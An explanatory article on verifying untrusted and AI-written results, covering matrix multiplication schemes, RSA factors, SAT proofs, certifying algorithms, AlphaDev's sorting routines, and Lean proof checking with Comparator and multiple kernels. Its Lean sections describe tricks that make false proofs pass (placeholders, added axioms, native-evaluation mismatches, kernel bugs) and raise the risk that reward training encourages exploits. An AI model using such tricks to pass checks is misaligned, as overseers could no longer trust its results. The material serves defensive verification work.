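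Swapped factors are harder to notice. If a programmer writes m₃ as (b₁₂ − b₂₂)a₁₁ instead of a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), the program passes every test on 2×2 matrices of numbers but fails once the recursion replaces the numbers with blocks. Sun also tests implementations on entries that do not commute to catch such mistakes.

The table of coefficients does not describe the code a matrix library needs to cut matrices into blocks, pad awkward sizes, decide when to stop recursing and reuse memory without overwriting values it still needs. Even Sidebottom's Lean theorem about a complete 3×3 program does not cover the surrounding library or the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions.

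### Choosing among correct schemes

Perminov counts at least 78,634 essentially different 23-term schemes for multiplying 3×3 matrices. All of them satisfy the Brent equations, so users need another criterion for choosing one. The schemes in his collection have between 139 and 278 nonzero coefficients. Some use only −1, 0 and 1, while others include larger whole numbers or fractions. He keeps one scheme for each pattern of ranks, preferring simple coefficients to fewer nonzero ones. He therefore leaves out his own record scheme, which has 138 nonzero coefficients but contains halves, and includes one with 146 nonzero coefficients, all 1 or −1, in its place.

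The same 48-term scheme can be written in different coordinates, and different goals can favour different versions. The sparsest version that Dumas and colleagues found has 624 nonzero coefficients and needs 230 operations besides the multiplications. Another version has 760 nonzero coefficients but needs only 204 such operations, because more of its factors are single matrix entries, which take no work to compute. The version designed for accuracy needed 284 when they published it in July.

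For large n, the recursive algorithm takes roughly a constant times n^2.79 arithmetic operations. Across the versions that Dumas and colleagues compare, the constant ranges from 10.84 down to 5.67, and the lowest belongs to a version that first converts the matrices to another basis. The slowest version would still satisfy a specification that asks only for a correct 48-term scheme.

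## What makes an answer checkable without trusting its source?

The Brent equations can settle whether a scheme is correct, whoever or whatever found it, because four conditions hold together.

| Condition | For a matrix multiplication scheme | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | The tensor fixes every coefficient of the product | If a sorting program only has to return numbers in ascending order, it can return 1, 2, 3 every time |
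| Finite certificate | The table of coefficients | Someone who says they solved a problem with pencil and paper has no way to prove it |
| Sound and cheap checker | A few lines of exact arithmetic | A checker that tolerates small errors accepts a 20-term approximation for 3×3 matrices |
| Small trusted base | The short checker and the computer it runs on | A bug in a large checking program can let a wrong answer through |

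Sorting shows how easily a specification can be incomplete. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) require the output to be in ascending order and to contain each number exactly as often as the input does. If the second condition required only that every output number appear somewhere in the input, a program could turn (3, 1, 2) into (1, 1, 1) and still meet the specification.

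Passing a check supports only the claim in the specification. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes that every report of AI-assisted research state both the claim its evidence supports and the stronger claim it does not support. Checking AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices supports the claim that 48 multiplications are enough, but not the stronger claim that 47 are too few.

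The more computing power a check needs, the fewer people can repeat it. Few readers have computers powerful enough to recheck Tomar's proof that no 22-term scheme exists modulo 2, so most have to rely on someone else's run.

### Short certificates and the RSA numbers

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, "Does this tensor have rank at most 47 modulo 2?" is in NP, because a decomposition with at most 47 terms proves a "yes". Finding the certificate may take far longer than checking it, and a "no" may have no short certificate.

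Factoring large numbers is one example. The RSA encryption system relies on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product, and the company behind it published a list of such products as a challenge. One of them, RSA-260, has 260 digits, or 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could confirm the claim by dividing RSA-260 by that number.

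Lu's method was much less clear, but that cast no doubt on the factor. He said he had used "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke. Hall reported the next day in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had seemingly not used AI, but mentioned conflicting posts from the account of Devin, Cognition's AI agent. kjfriedo's Slovak report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited graphics processors and AI agents.

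The record fell again 16 days later, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 years of processor time. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors. The factors end in 557919 and 513489. Multiplying these endings gives 286,485,269,391, whose last six digits match those of RSA-896. A wrong pair could pass that spot check, but not the full multiplication, which a computer finishes in a tiny fraction of a second.

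Multiplying the two factors does not show that they are prime. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, lists the larger factor of RSA-260 as a prime in a public database. Vaughan Pratt proved in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate of its primality.

### Proving that no solution exists

A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets every condition in a list. If the answer is "yes", the solver can print such an assignment as a certificate, using one bit per variable, and a checker goes through the conditions once. If the answer is "no", the solver has to rule out all 2ⁿ assignments, which takes a very different kind of certificate.

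It does this with a *refutation*, which adds new conditions until they contradict one another. For example, suppose the conditions are "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y".

1. The refutation adds the condition "x". To check this step, suppose x is false. The first condition then requires y to be true and the second requires it to be false, which is impossible.
2. Since x must be true, the third condition requires y to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. No assignment works.

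*DRAT* is a standard file format for such proofs. It lets the solver delete conditions it no longer needs. It also lets the solver add certain conditions that do not follow from the earlier ones, provided they cannot make a solvable list unsolvable. A DRAT checker has to work out which earlier conditions justify each step. Files in the related *LRAT* format list those conditions, so the checker can be much simpler. Researchers have used proof assistants to prove some LRAT checkers correct.

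Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 how much larger a proof of "no" can be than a certificate for "yes". They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They found such a colouring for n = 7,824, and the certificate is the list of 7,824 colours, which fits in a kilobyte. Their DRAT proof that no such colouring exists for n = 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes.

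Some of this length is unavoidable in a given proof format. *Resolution* is a basic method that derives each new condition from two earlier ones. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes if each hole holds only one. DRAT's extra rule allows short proofs of the same fact. Nobody knows whether some format allows a short proof of unsolvability for every unsolvable list of conditions.

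### Programs that justify their answers

For some problems, both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates, so a program can print one with every answer. Such a program is a *certifying algorithm*, which McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) define in *Certifying Algorithms* as one that supplies each output with an easily verified proof that no bug has corrupted it.

Mehlhorn's lecture slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, use two-colouring as an example. The input is a *graph*, a set of points with lines joining some of them. The question is whether each point can have one of two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The program prints the colouring if the answer is "yes", and if the answer is "no" it prints an *odd cycle*, a closed loop with an odd number of lines.

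Take five points with the lines A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E and D–E.

1. The program colours A red, its neighbours B and C blue, and their other neighbours D and E red.
2. It finds that the line D–E joins two red points.
3. It traces D and E back to A. The routes D–B–A and E–C–A, together with the line D–E, form a loop of five lines.

Two colours must alternate around a loop, so a loop with an odd number of lines cannot be coloured. The user only has to confirm that the five lines are in the graph and form a loop. The same method works for any connected graph. If a line joins two points of the same colour, both are equally far from the starting point. Their routes back to where they meet have the same length, so the routes and the joining line form a loop with an odd number of lines.

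Someone must also prove that if the input is valid and the certificate passes, the output meets the specification. Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn call this the *witness property*. The argument about alternating colours proves it for odd cycles.

Checking answers to other problems relies on deeper theorems. A graph is *planar* if it can be drawn on a flat surface without any lines crossing. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* recounts how the planarity test in the software library LEDA wrongly rejected some planar graphs. LEDA's developers adopted certifying algorithms around 1995. The new test prints a plan for the drawing if the graph is planar. If not, it points out one of two basic patterns in the graph. Kazimierz Kuratowski proved that every non-planar graph contains at least one of these patterns.

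Mehlhorn points out that a supplier can keep the program secret and publish only the checker. DeepMind did something similar when it released AlphaTensor's schemes without the training code. Rizkallah explains in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that proving a complex algorithm correct in reasonable time is difficult, while proving its checker correct is feasible.

### Checking a program once or checking every output

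A matrix multiplication scheme needs checking only once, because a scheme that passes is correct for all inputs. A certifying program proves each answer separately by supplying a certificate with it. Individual answers can also be checked without a certificate, and Rūsiņš Freivalds published a particularly simple way to do this for matrix multiplication in the 1970s.

Suppose an untrusted program returns C as the product of two n×n matrices A and B. The user picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, then computes Br, A(Br) and Cr. If A(Br) differs from Cr, the program's answer is wrong. Each of the three steps takes about n² operations, while multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications.

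If C is wrong, one round misses the error with probability at most ½:

1. Let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j.
2. Entry i of Dr is d·rⱼ plus terms that do not involve rⱼ.
3. Once the other entries of r are fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes entry i by d. At most one of the two values can make entry i zero.

After k independent rounds, the probability of missing the error is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so twenty rounds bring it below one in a million. For 10,000×10,000 matrices, those twenty rounds take about 6 billion operations, compared with a trillion multiplications for the ordinary method.

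The version of Strassen's scheme with a sign error gave C the rows (19, 22) and (43, 6), with 6 in place of 50. There are four possible lists r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 6) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 49) | Yes |

As with random test matrices, the user must choose r after C is fixed. With floating-point numbers, rounding can make even a good answer fail an exact comparison, so the test needs a tolerance and gives weaker assurance.

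Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory of *program checking* in 1989. Their checker may run the untrusted program on further inputs besides the user's. It always accepts if the program is correct on all inputs, and it rejects with high probability if the program's output on the user's input is wrong.

One example is checking a program's claim that two graphs, G and H, differ in more than the names of their points. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names of the chosen graph's points, and asks the program whether the result matches G. If the graphs do differ, a correct program answers "yes" for a shuffled G and "no" for a shuffled H. If they are really the same, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one was chosen, so the program's answer agrees with the coin only half the time. Twenty rounds will then almost certainly expose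 the error.

Checking each output also catches compiler bugs and hardware faults that affect that output. The program discussed earlier, which returns zeros whenever a₁₁ is 7,919, would pass most tests run in advance, but Freivalds' test would almost certainly catch it whenever it gave a wrong answer. The user would still need another way to get the right answer. The test also has to run on every output, because a pass applies only to the output tested.

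### AlphaDev's sorting programs

For some simple programs, a finite set of tests proves correctness on all inputs. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that writes short sorting routines in assembly language, the basic instructions of a processor. Like AlphaTensor, it plays a single-player game, but each move adds an instruction to a program. It found routines that sort three, four and five numbers with 17, 28 and 42 instructions, compared with 18, 28 and 46 for the best human versions.

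These routines can copy a number, compare two numbers, and copy a number only if the last comparison had a certain result. They do no arithmetic and contain no constants to compare the numbers with, so their behaviour depends only on how the inputs are ordered by size. A routine takes the same steps on (40, −7, 900) as on (2, 1, 3), so testing one example of every possible order, including ties, covers all inputs.

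For three numbers there are 13 cases: six with all the numbers different, six with exactly two equal, and one with all three equal. Mankowitz and colleagues ran candidates on every such case and give the counts for longer lists.

| Numbers to sort | Orders without ties | Orders including ties | Lists of 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 | 64 |
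| 7 | 5,040 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 |

A program can sort every arrangement of n different numbers and still fail when some of the numbers are equal, although Ullrich and Hack state that such a program is correct for all inputs. The following program for two numbers, x and y, is a counterexample. It uses only instructions that their model allows, with s as a spare storage location.

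1. Compare x and y.
2. If x < y, copy x into s.
3. If x > y, copy y into s.
4. If x > y, copy x into y.
5. Copy s into x.

The program turns both (1, 2) and (2, 1) into (1, 2). But if both numbers are 5, neither copy into s happens, so if s started at 0, the result is (0, 5). The program that Ullrich and Hack print for three numbers handles ties correctly.

For six or more numbers, testing every order slowed AlphaDev's training. Fewer tests are needed for a *sorting network*, a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. By a theorem called the *zero-one principle*, a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list. The theorem doesn't automatically apply to AlphaDev's programs, because they compare and copy in separate instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues found a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s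 and 1s but fails on (4, 3, 2, 1). They proved that 0s and 1s are still enough if the program's conditional copies meet an extra condition, which can also be checked using only 0s and 1s. AlphaDev then searched only among programs that met this condition, so 256 tests were enough for eight numbers.

Mankowitz and colleagues checked AlphaDev's routine for decoding numbers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format less thoroughly, using 80 inputs that covered common cases. The routine takes up to five bytes, which can have about 1.1 trillion different values. It also does arithmetic with constants, so the argument about order does not apply, and the 80 tests do not prove it correct.

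The team also rewrote the sorting routines in C++ for a standard software library before people used them. A compiler turns that version into new machine instructions, so the exhaustive tests of the original routines do not cover the translation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaDev* repository provides the assembly versions and a program that tests them. The sorting library djbsort includes tools that verify the output of its compiled code for every possible input of a chosen size.

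Showing that no shorter program exists is much harder. Mankowitz and colleagues searched a space of roughly 10³² programs, using shortcuts to skip many of them, and concluded after more than three days that sorting three numbers takes at least 17 instructions. Neri disputed this in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* with two shorter programs, one of which works only for non-negative numbers. An exhaustive search proves a minimum only for the instructions and rules it covers. For four numbers, Ullrich and Hack proved that the minimum in their model is 20 instructions, not counting those that load and store the numbers. Their proof leaves out inputs with equal numbers, but this does not weaken the result, because a program that fails when all the numbers are different is wrong anyway.

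### Rice's theorem and programs with proofs

No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that, for any given property of what a program computes, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it. The only exceptions are properties that all programs share or that none has.

No algorithm can always tell whether a program multiplies matrices correctly. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P stops on any input x, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. We would give it a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then multiplies its two matrices in the ordinary way. This new program is correct exactly when P stops on x.

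Rice's theorem applies to methods that must handle every program. It does not rule out complete checks for restricted formats, such as tables of coefficients or sorting routines without loops, or a checker that accepts only programs that come with a valid proof. Such a checker will reject correct programs that lack a proof, but the supplier can write a program that comes with one.

George Necula and Peter Lee developed this approach in the 1990s as *proof-carrying code*. It lets a computer, the host, run machine code from a stranger:

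1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it.
2. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it follows the policy.
3. The host goes through the program and works out which logical statements must be true for it to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes those statements.

Suppose the program tests that i < n, then reads entry i from a list whose entries are numbered from 0 to n − 1. The host's statement is that i lies between 0 and n − 1 whenever i < n. This statement has no valid proof, because i could be −1. If the supplier adds a test that i is at least 0, the statement follows immediately.

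If someone alters the program in transit, the host derives its statements from the altered version. Either the original proof no longer proves them and the host rejects the program, or the altered program still follows the policy. The host has to trust its policy, the software that derives the statements, the proof checker and the hardware, but not the supplier, the supplier's compiler or whatever wrote the proof. Under a policy that covers only memory, a sorting program that returns the wrong numbers could still pass.

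## Can an AI-written proof be trusted because a proof assistant accepts it?

In Lean, much as in proof-carrying code, a supplier writes the proof and a small program checks it. An AI-written proof is very probably valid if Lean accepts it and it also passes the stronger checks that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted files. An ordinary successful build gives much less assurance, because a Lean file can contain code that interferes with the check.

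### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete Lean theorem:

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The text before `:=` is the *statement*. It takes any two statements p and q, together with a proof h that both are true (∧ means "and"), and concludes that q and p are true. The text after `:=` is the *proof term*. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p followed by a proof of q, so h.1 proves p and h.2 proves q. The *kernel*, the part of Lean that checks finished proofs, works through the term:

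1. The conclusion q ∧ p calls for a pair whose first part proves q and whose second part proves p.
2. The first part is h.2, which proves q.
3. The second part is h.1, which proves p, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

The kernel would reject the term ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because h.1 is a proof of p, and a proof of q is required there. The kernel can also calculate. It accepts `theorem sum : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl` because both sides come to 4, and `rfl` is the rule that everything equals itself.

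Proof terms for serious theorems are too long to write by hand, so people and AI systems mostly write *tactics*, commands that build the term for them. According to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic produces. Tactics are therefore part of the searcher, like AlphaTensor's neural network.

An *axiom* is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. The command `#print axioms and_flip` lists every axiom that the theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems, and in this case there are none.

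### How this differs from the Brent equations

| | Matrix multiplication scheme | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Specification | The tensor, which one short rule generates for every matrix size | A formal statement, which someone writes afresh for each theorem |
| Certificate | A table of coefficients | A proof term |
| Checker | A few lines of exact arithmetic | A kernel with thousands of lines of code |
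| What a rejection means | The scheme is wrong | This proof fails, but the statement may still be true |

Anyone who has confirmed the rule for the tensor can reuse it for every scheme. A Lean statement is new each time and may rest on thousands of lines of definitions, so Lean's acceptance of the proof does not show that the statement matches what its author meant.

The kernel is longer than the Brent checker because it has to handle every kind of mathematics, and a bug in it can do more damage. A bug in the Brent checker could let through a wrong scheme, but if a bug in the kernel lets through a proof of one false statement, that proof can be used to prove every other false statement. For example, if 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal. Lean's standard false statement is called `False`, and a checker is sound only if nobody can get it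 to accept a proof of `False`.

In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any collection of Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it. The questions, from the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), are whether the formal statement matches the claim in words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the official kernel. Only a reader can answer the first, but software can largely answer the other three. Buzzard's main example was the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. He had no reason to think any would fail, but many had not yet been through all the tests.

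### Builds that succeed without a proof

Lean's editor puts two blue check marks next to a theorem when the kernel has accepted it. They can appear even if the theorem depends on something that nobody has proved:

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
```

`sorry` is a placeholder that lets people postpone a proof. Lean gives a warning at `helper`, but `result` still gets its check marks because it follows from `helper`. Someone could also declare 2 + 2 = 5 as a new axiom and cite it. The command `#print axioms result` reveals both problems by listing `sorryAx` if any step in the chain uses a placeholder, and any added axiom by name.

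*Native evaluation* is harder to judge because people also use it for good reasons. Lean compiles a long calculation to machine code, runs it and records the answer as an axiom. This is much faster than doing the calculation inside the kernel, but Lean can accept a false theorem if the compiled code disagrees with the logical definition, as Tomar's toy checker showed.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates this with a few lines that received the blue check marks in September. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and its real proof is very long. The security company had found a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a text. For a certain extreme input, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Together, the two results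 "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` showed a fourth axiom beside the three standard ones. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later.

Lean is also a programming language, and a file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it. That code could store a theorem without sending it to the kernel, change how Lean reads the statement, or delete the user's files. Lean has a tool that reads the stored theorems and runs them through the kernel, which catches any that skipped it during the build. But the tool assumes the stored files are in a valid format, according to Lean's manual, and an attacker could tamper with those files too.

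*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a page on the auditing site Go Check Yourself, presents seven tiny files that Sonny built to show which checks catch which tricks. All seven build successfully, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one treats 1 as a prime number. Printing the axioms exposes two of the fakes, and rechecking the stored theorems with the kernel exposes a third. The other three tamper with definitions or types, so every kernel accepts them, and a reader has to find the problem in the formal statement and its definitions.

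The current edition of Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends always checking possibly malicious proofs with a program called Comparator.

### Comparator

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, originally built Comparator for competitions in which AI systems solve mathematics problems. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the check goes as follows:

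1. The user writes a challenge file that contains the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The supplier sends a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
2. Comparator builds each file in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what the code can change on the computer.
3. It exports the results as plain data.
4. It confirms that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, are identical in the two exports.
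5. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's official kernel and, if the user asks, through nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Any code in the solution runs during the second step, inside the sandbox. After the export, the proof is data, like a table of coefficients, and the kernel can check it without running anything the supplier wrote. The user must still trust the sandbox, Comparator, at least one of the kernels, and the challenge file with everything it imports. The check is also unreliable if the user built the solution outside the sandbox beforehand, because the solution's code could then have altered the challenge.

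Comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the challenge leaves a definition for the supplier to fill in. In the documentation's example, the challenge asks for an answer, meant to be "true" or "false", and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A supplier could give the Riemann hypothesis itself as the answer and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator would accept this, so someone has to check the definition the supplier filled in.

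### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and the official kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug as issue #14576. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. They released a corrected version the same day.

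The bug was in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is *nested* because it mentions trees inside another type, the list, and the kernel has to rewrite nested definitions in a simpler form before using them. In some cases the rewriting dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it, so an invalid expression in that part could go undetected. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic. The part of Lean that processes ordinary files would have caught the invalid expression, but code in a file can bypass it and send a definition straight to the kernel.

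Comparator did not stop the trick, according to Lean's release note of July 28 (2026). Comparator keeps the supplier's code away from the kernel, but the invalid definition was in the exported data, which the same faulty kernel read. Isolation had worked against another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release note of July 22 (2026), exploiting that bug required malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator users were safe.

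Nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug. When a proof term takes one part out of a larger object, as h.1 does, it includes the name of the object's type. Kumar used a week-old version of nanoda that did not check this name. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that the official kernel never checked. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

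Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon found several more programming mistakes in the kernel by searching it with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's release notes of August 10, 2026 list five soundness bugs fixed in that version and one possible soundness issue. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, could make Comparator accept a false theorem if Comparator ran only the official kernel.

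Like Lean, the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) was affected. Earlier in 2026, a researcher using Claude found seven bugs in its kernel.

### Do more kernels help?

De Moura's answer to these bugs is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. A false proof then has to exploit a bug in every kernel, and a disagreement between two kernels reveals that something is wrong. He argues that the Collatz case supports this approach because it required two separate bugs, one of which already had a fix. Nanoda also caught every bug that Selsam found.

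In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Writing two days after the fix, he said he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Nanoda had missed this one too. Paulson would rather put less in the kernel. Lean's kernel includes rules for defining new types, whereas the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4 start from a few basic principles and build such types from them. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the construction cannot make the system prove something false, because the construction lies outside the kernel.

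The Collatz bug supports Paulson on this point, since it was in code that those systems do not need in their kernels. His preferred design does not store proofs. Instead, the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. De Moura has a good reply for untrusted AI-written files, which is that a stored proof can be checked by a kernel running in a separate process, where the supplier's code cannot reach it. The bug that Hulin found shows the value of that separation. The two ideas are compatible, because a system could have a small kernel and still export its proofs.

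Selsam's search makes Paulson's remark about independent checkers look weaker, because nanoda rejects proofs that the faulty official kernel would have accepted. But people found those bugs by looking for them, and nobody has reported nanoda catching a false theorem whose author believed it.

A second kernel helps more against accidental errors than against deliberate deception. A proof that accidentally triggers a bug in one kernel is very unlikely to trigger an unrelated bug in another. But someone trying to deceive the checkers can look for a bug in each kernel and combine them, as in the Collatz disproof. More kernels make this harder, because the bugs must all be unfixed at the same time and a single proof must exploit them all.

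Counting kernels can also overstate their independence. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same Collatz bug as the official one because Carneiro had carried over that part of the official design. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that ordinary testing is a weak defence against soundness bugs because they are rare and tend to be in places that developers never thought to test.

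No AI system is known to have cheated this way unprompted. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He also describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's checkers and in other proof assistants, after AI models became good at finding them. His observation is reassuring about the proofs people have examined so far, but training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof would also reward a successful exploit, so the risk could grow as models get better at finding bugs.

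### Proving that a kernel is correct

Developers can prove that a kernel never accepts a false theorem, instead of adding more kernels that might have bugs. Claude wrote such a kernel, called con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls it the first kernel for Lean written in Lean and proved consistent. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there are objects in set theory for which all of them are true. `False` is not true of any objects, so con-leche never accepts a proof of it.

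This guarantee has limits:

- The proof assumes that set theory itself is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.
- Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle have let a mistake through.
- The proof is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it.

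To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs go through different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels, called nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` checks a project with all four, the official kernel, and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. The five kernels have at most three independent designs between them, because lean4lean closely follows the official kernel and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. They also all read the same exported data, so an error in the export could affect them all.

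The extra assurance need not take much time. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds using eight processor threads. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people who wanted to check it turned to con-leche.

### Rebuilding a proof

A proof has to compile before anyone can export it, and Lean code that compiled last month may not compile today. In November 2026, *The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site. Two files had stopped compiling under the latest version of Lean. Eight theorems in other files now relied on an extra standard axiom, `Classical.choice`, although nobody had edited them. Lean's library had changed its proof of a basic fact about equality, and the new proof used that axiom.

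The site repaired the files without changing any of their statements, and all the kernels then accepted them. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for checking the files had specified a Lean version. A table of coefficients doesn't depend on a software version, so any program that does exact arithmetic can check Laderman's scheme from 1976.

Size is a bigger obstacle. Any laptop can check a matrix multiplication scheme, but Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, he tried to compile it in a sandbox on his own machine but quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. The proof compiled after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

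As with Tomar's proof, most readers have to rely on someone else's run. Running several kernels is even harder, and de Moura says the current way of using external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. At least one Lean project has already passed 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. He wants a more compact export format and external checkers that can recheck only the changed parts of a project. Until those exist, the largest AI-written proofs are the hardest to check with a second kernel.

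## Can AI-written code be proved to meet a specification?

Lean can check proofs about programs as well as proofs in pure mathematics. For a program, the theorem states how the output must relate to the input, and the proof covers every allowed input. By late 2026, AI systems could prove most short functions correct when the specification was clear, and they had helped verify parts of some widely used libraries. But a proof does not rule out faults in parts of the program that no theorem covers, or in the software that runs the program. A blogger found one fault of each kind by testing a compression library that an AI had written and proved correct.

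### Specifying binary search

Binary search looks for a number x in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain it. Here is a version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Positions in the list start at 0.

```
method Search(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (found: bool)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures found <==> exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == x
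{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] != x
    invariant forall i :: hi <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != x
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] == x { return true; }
    if a[mid] < x { lo := mid + 1; } else { hi := mid; }
  }
  return false;
}
```

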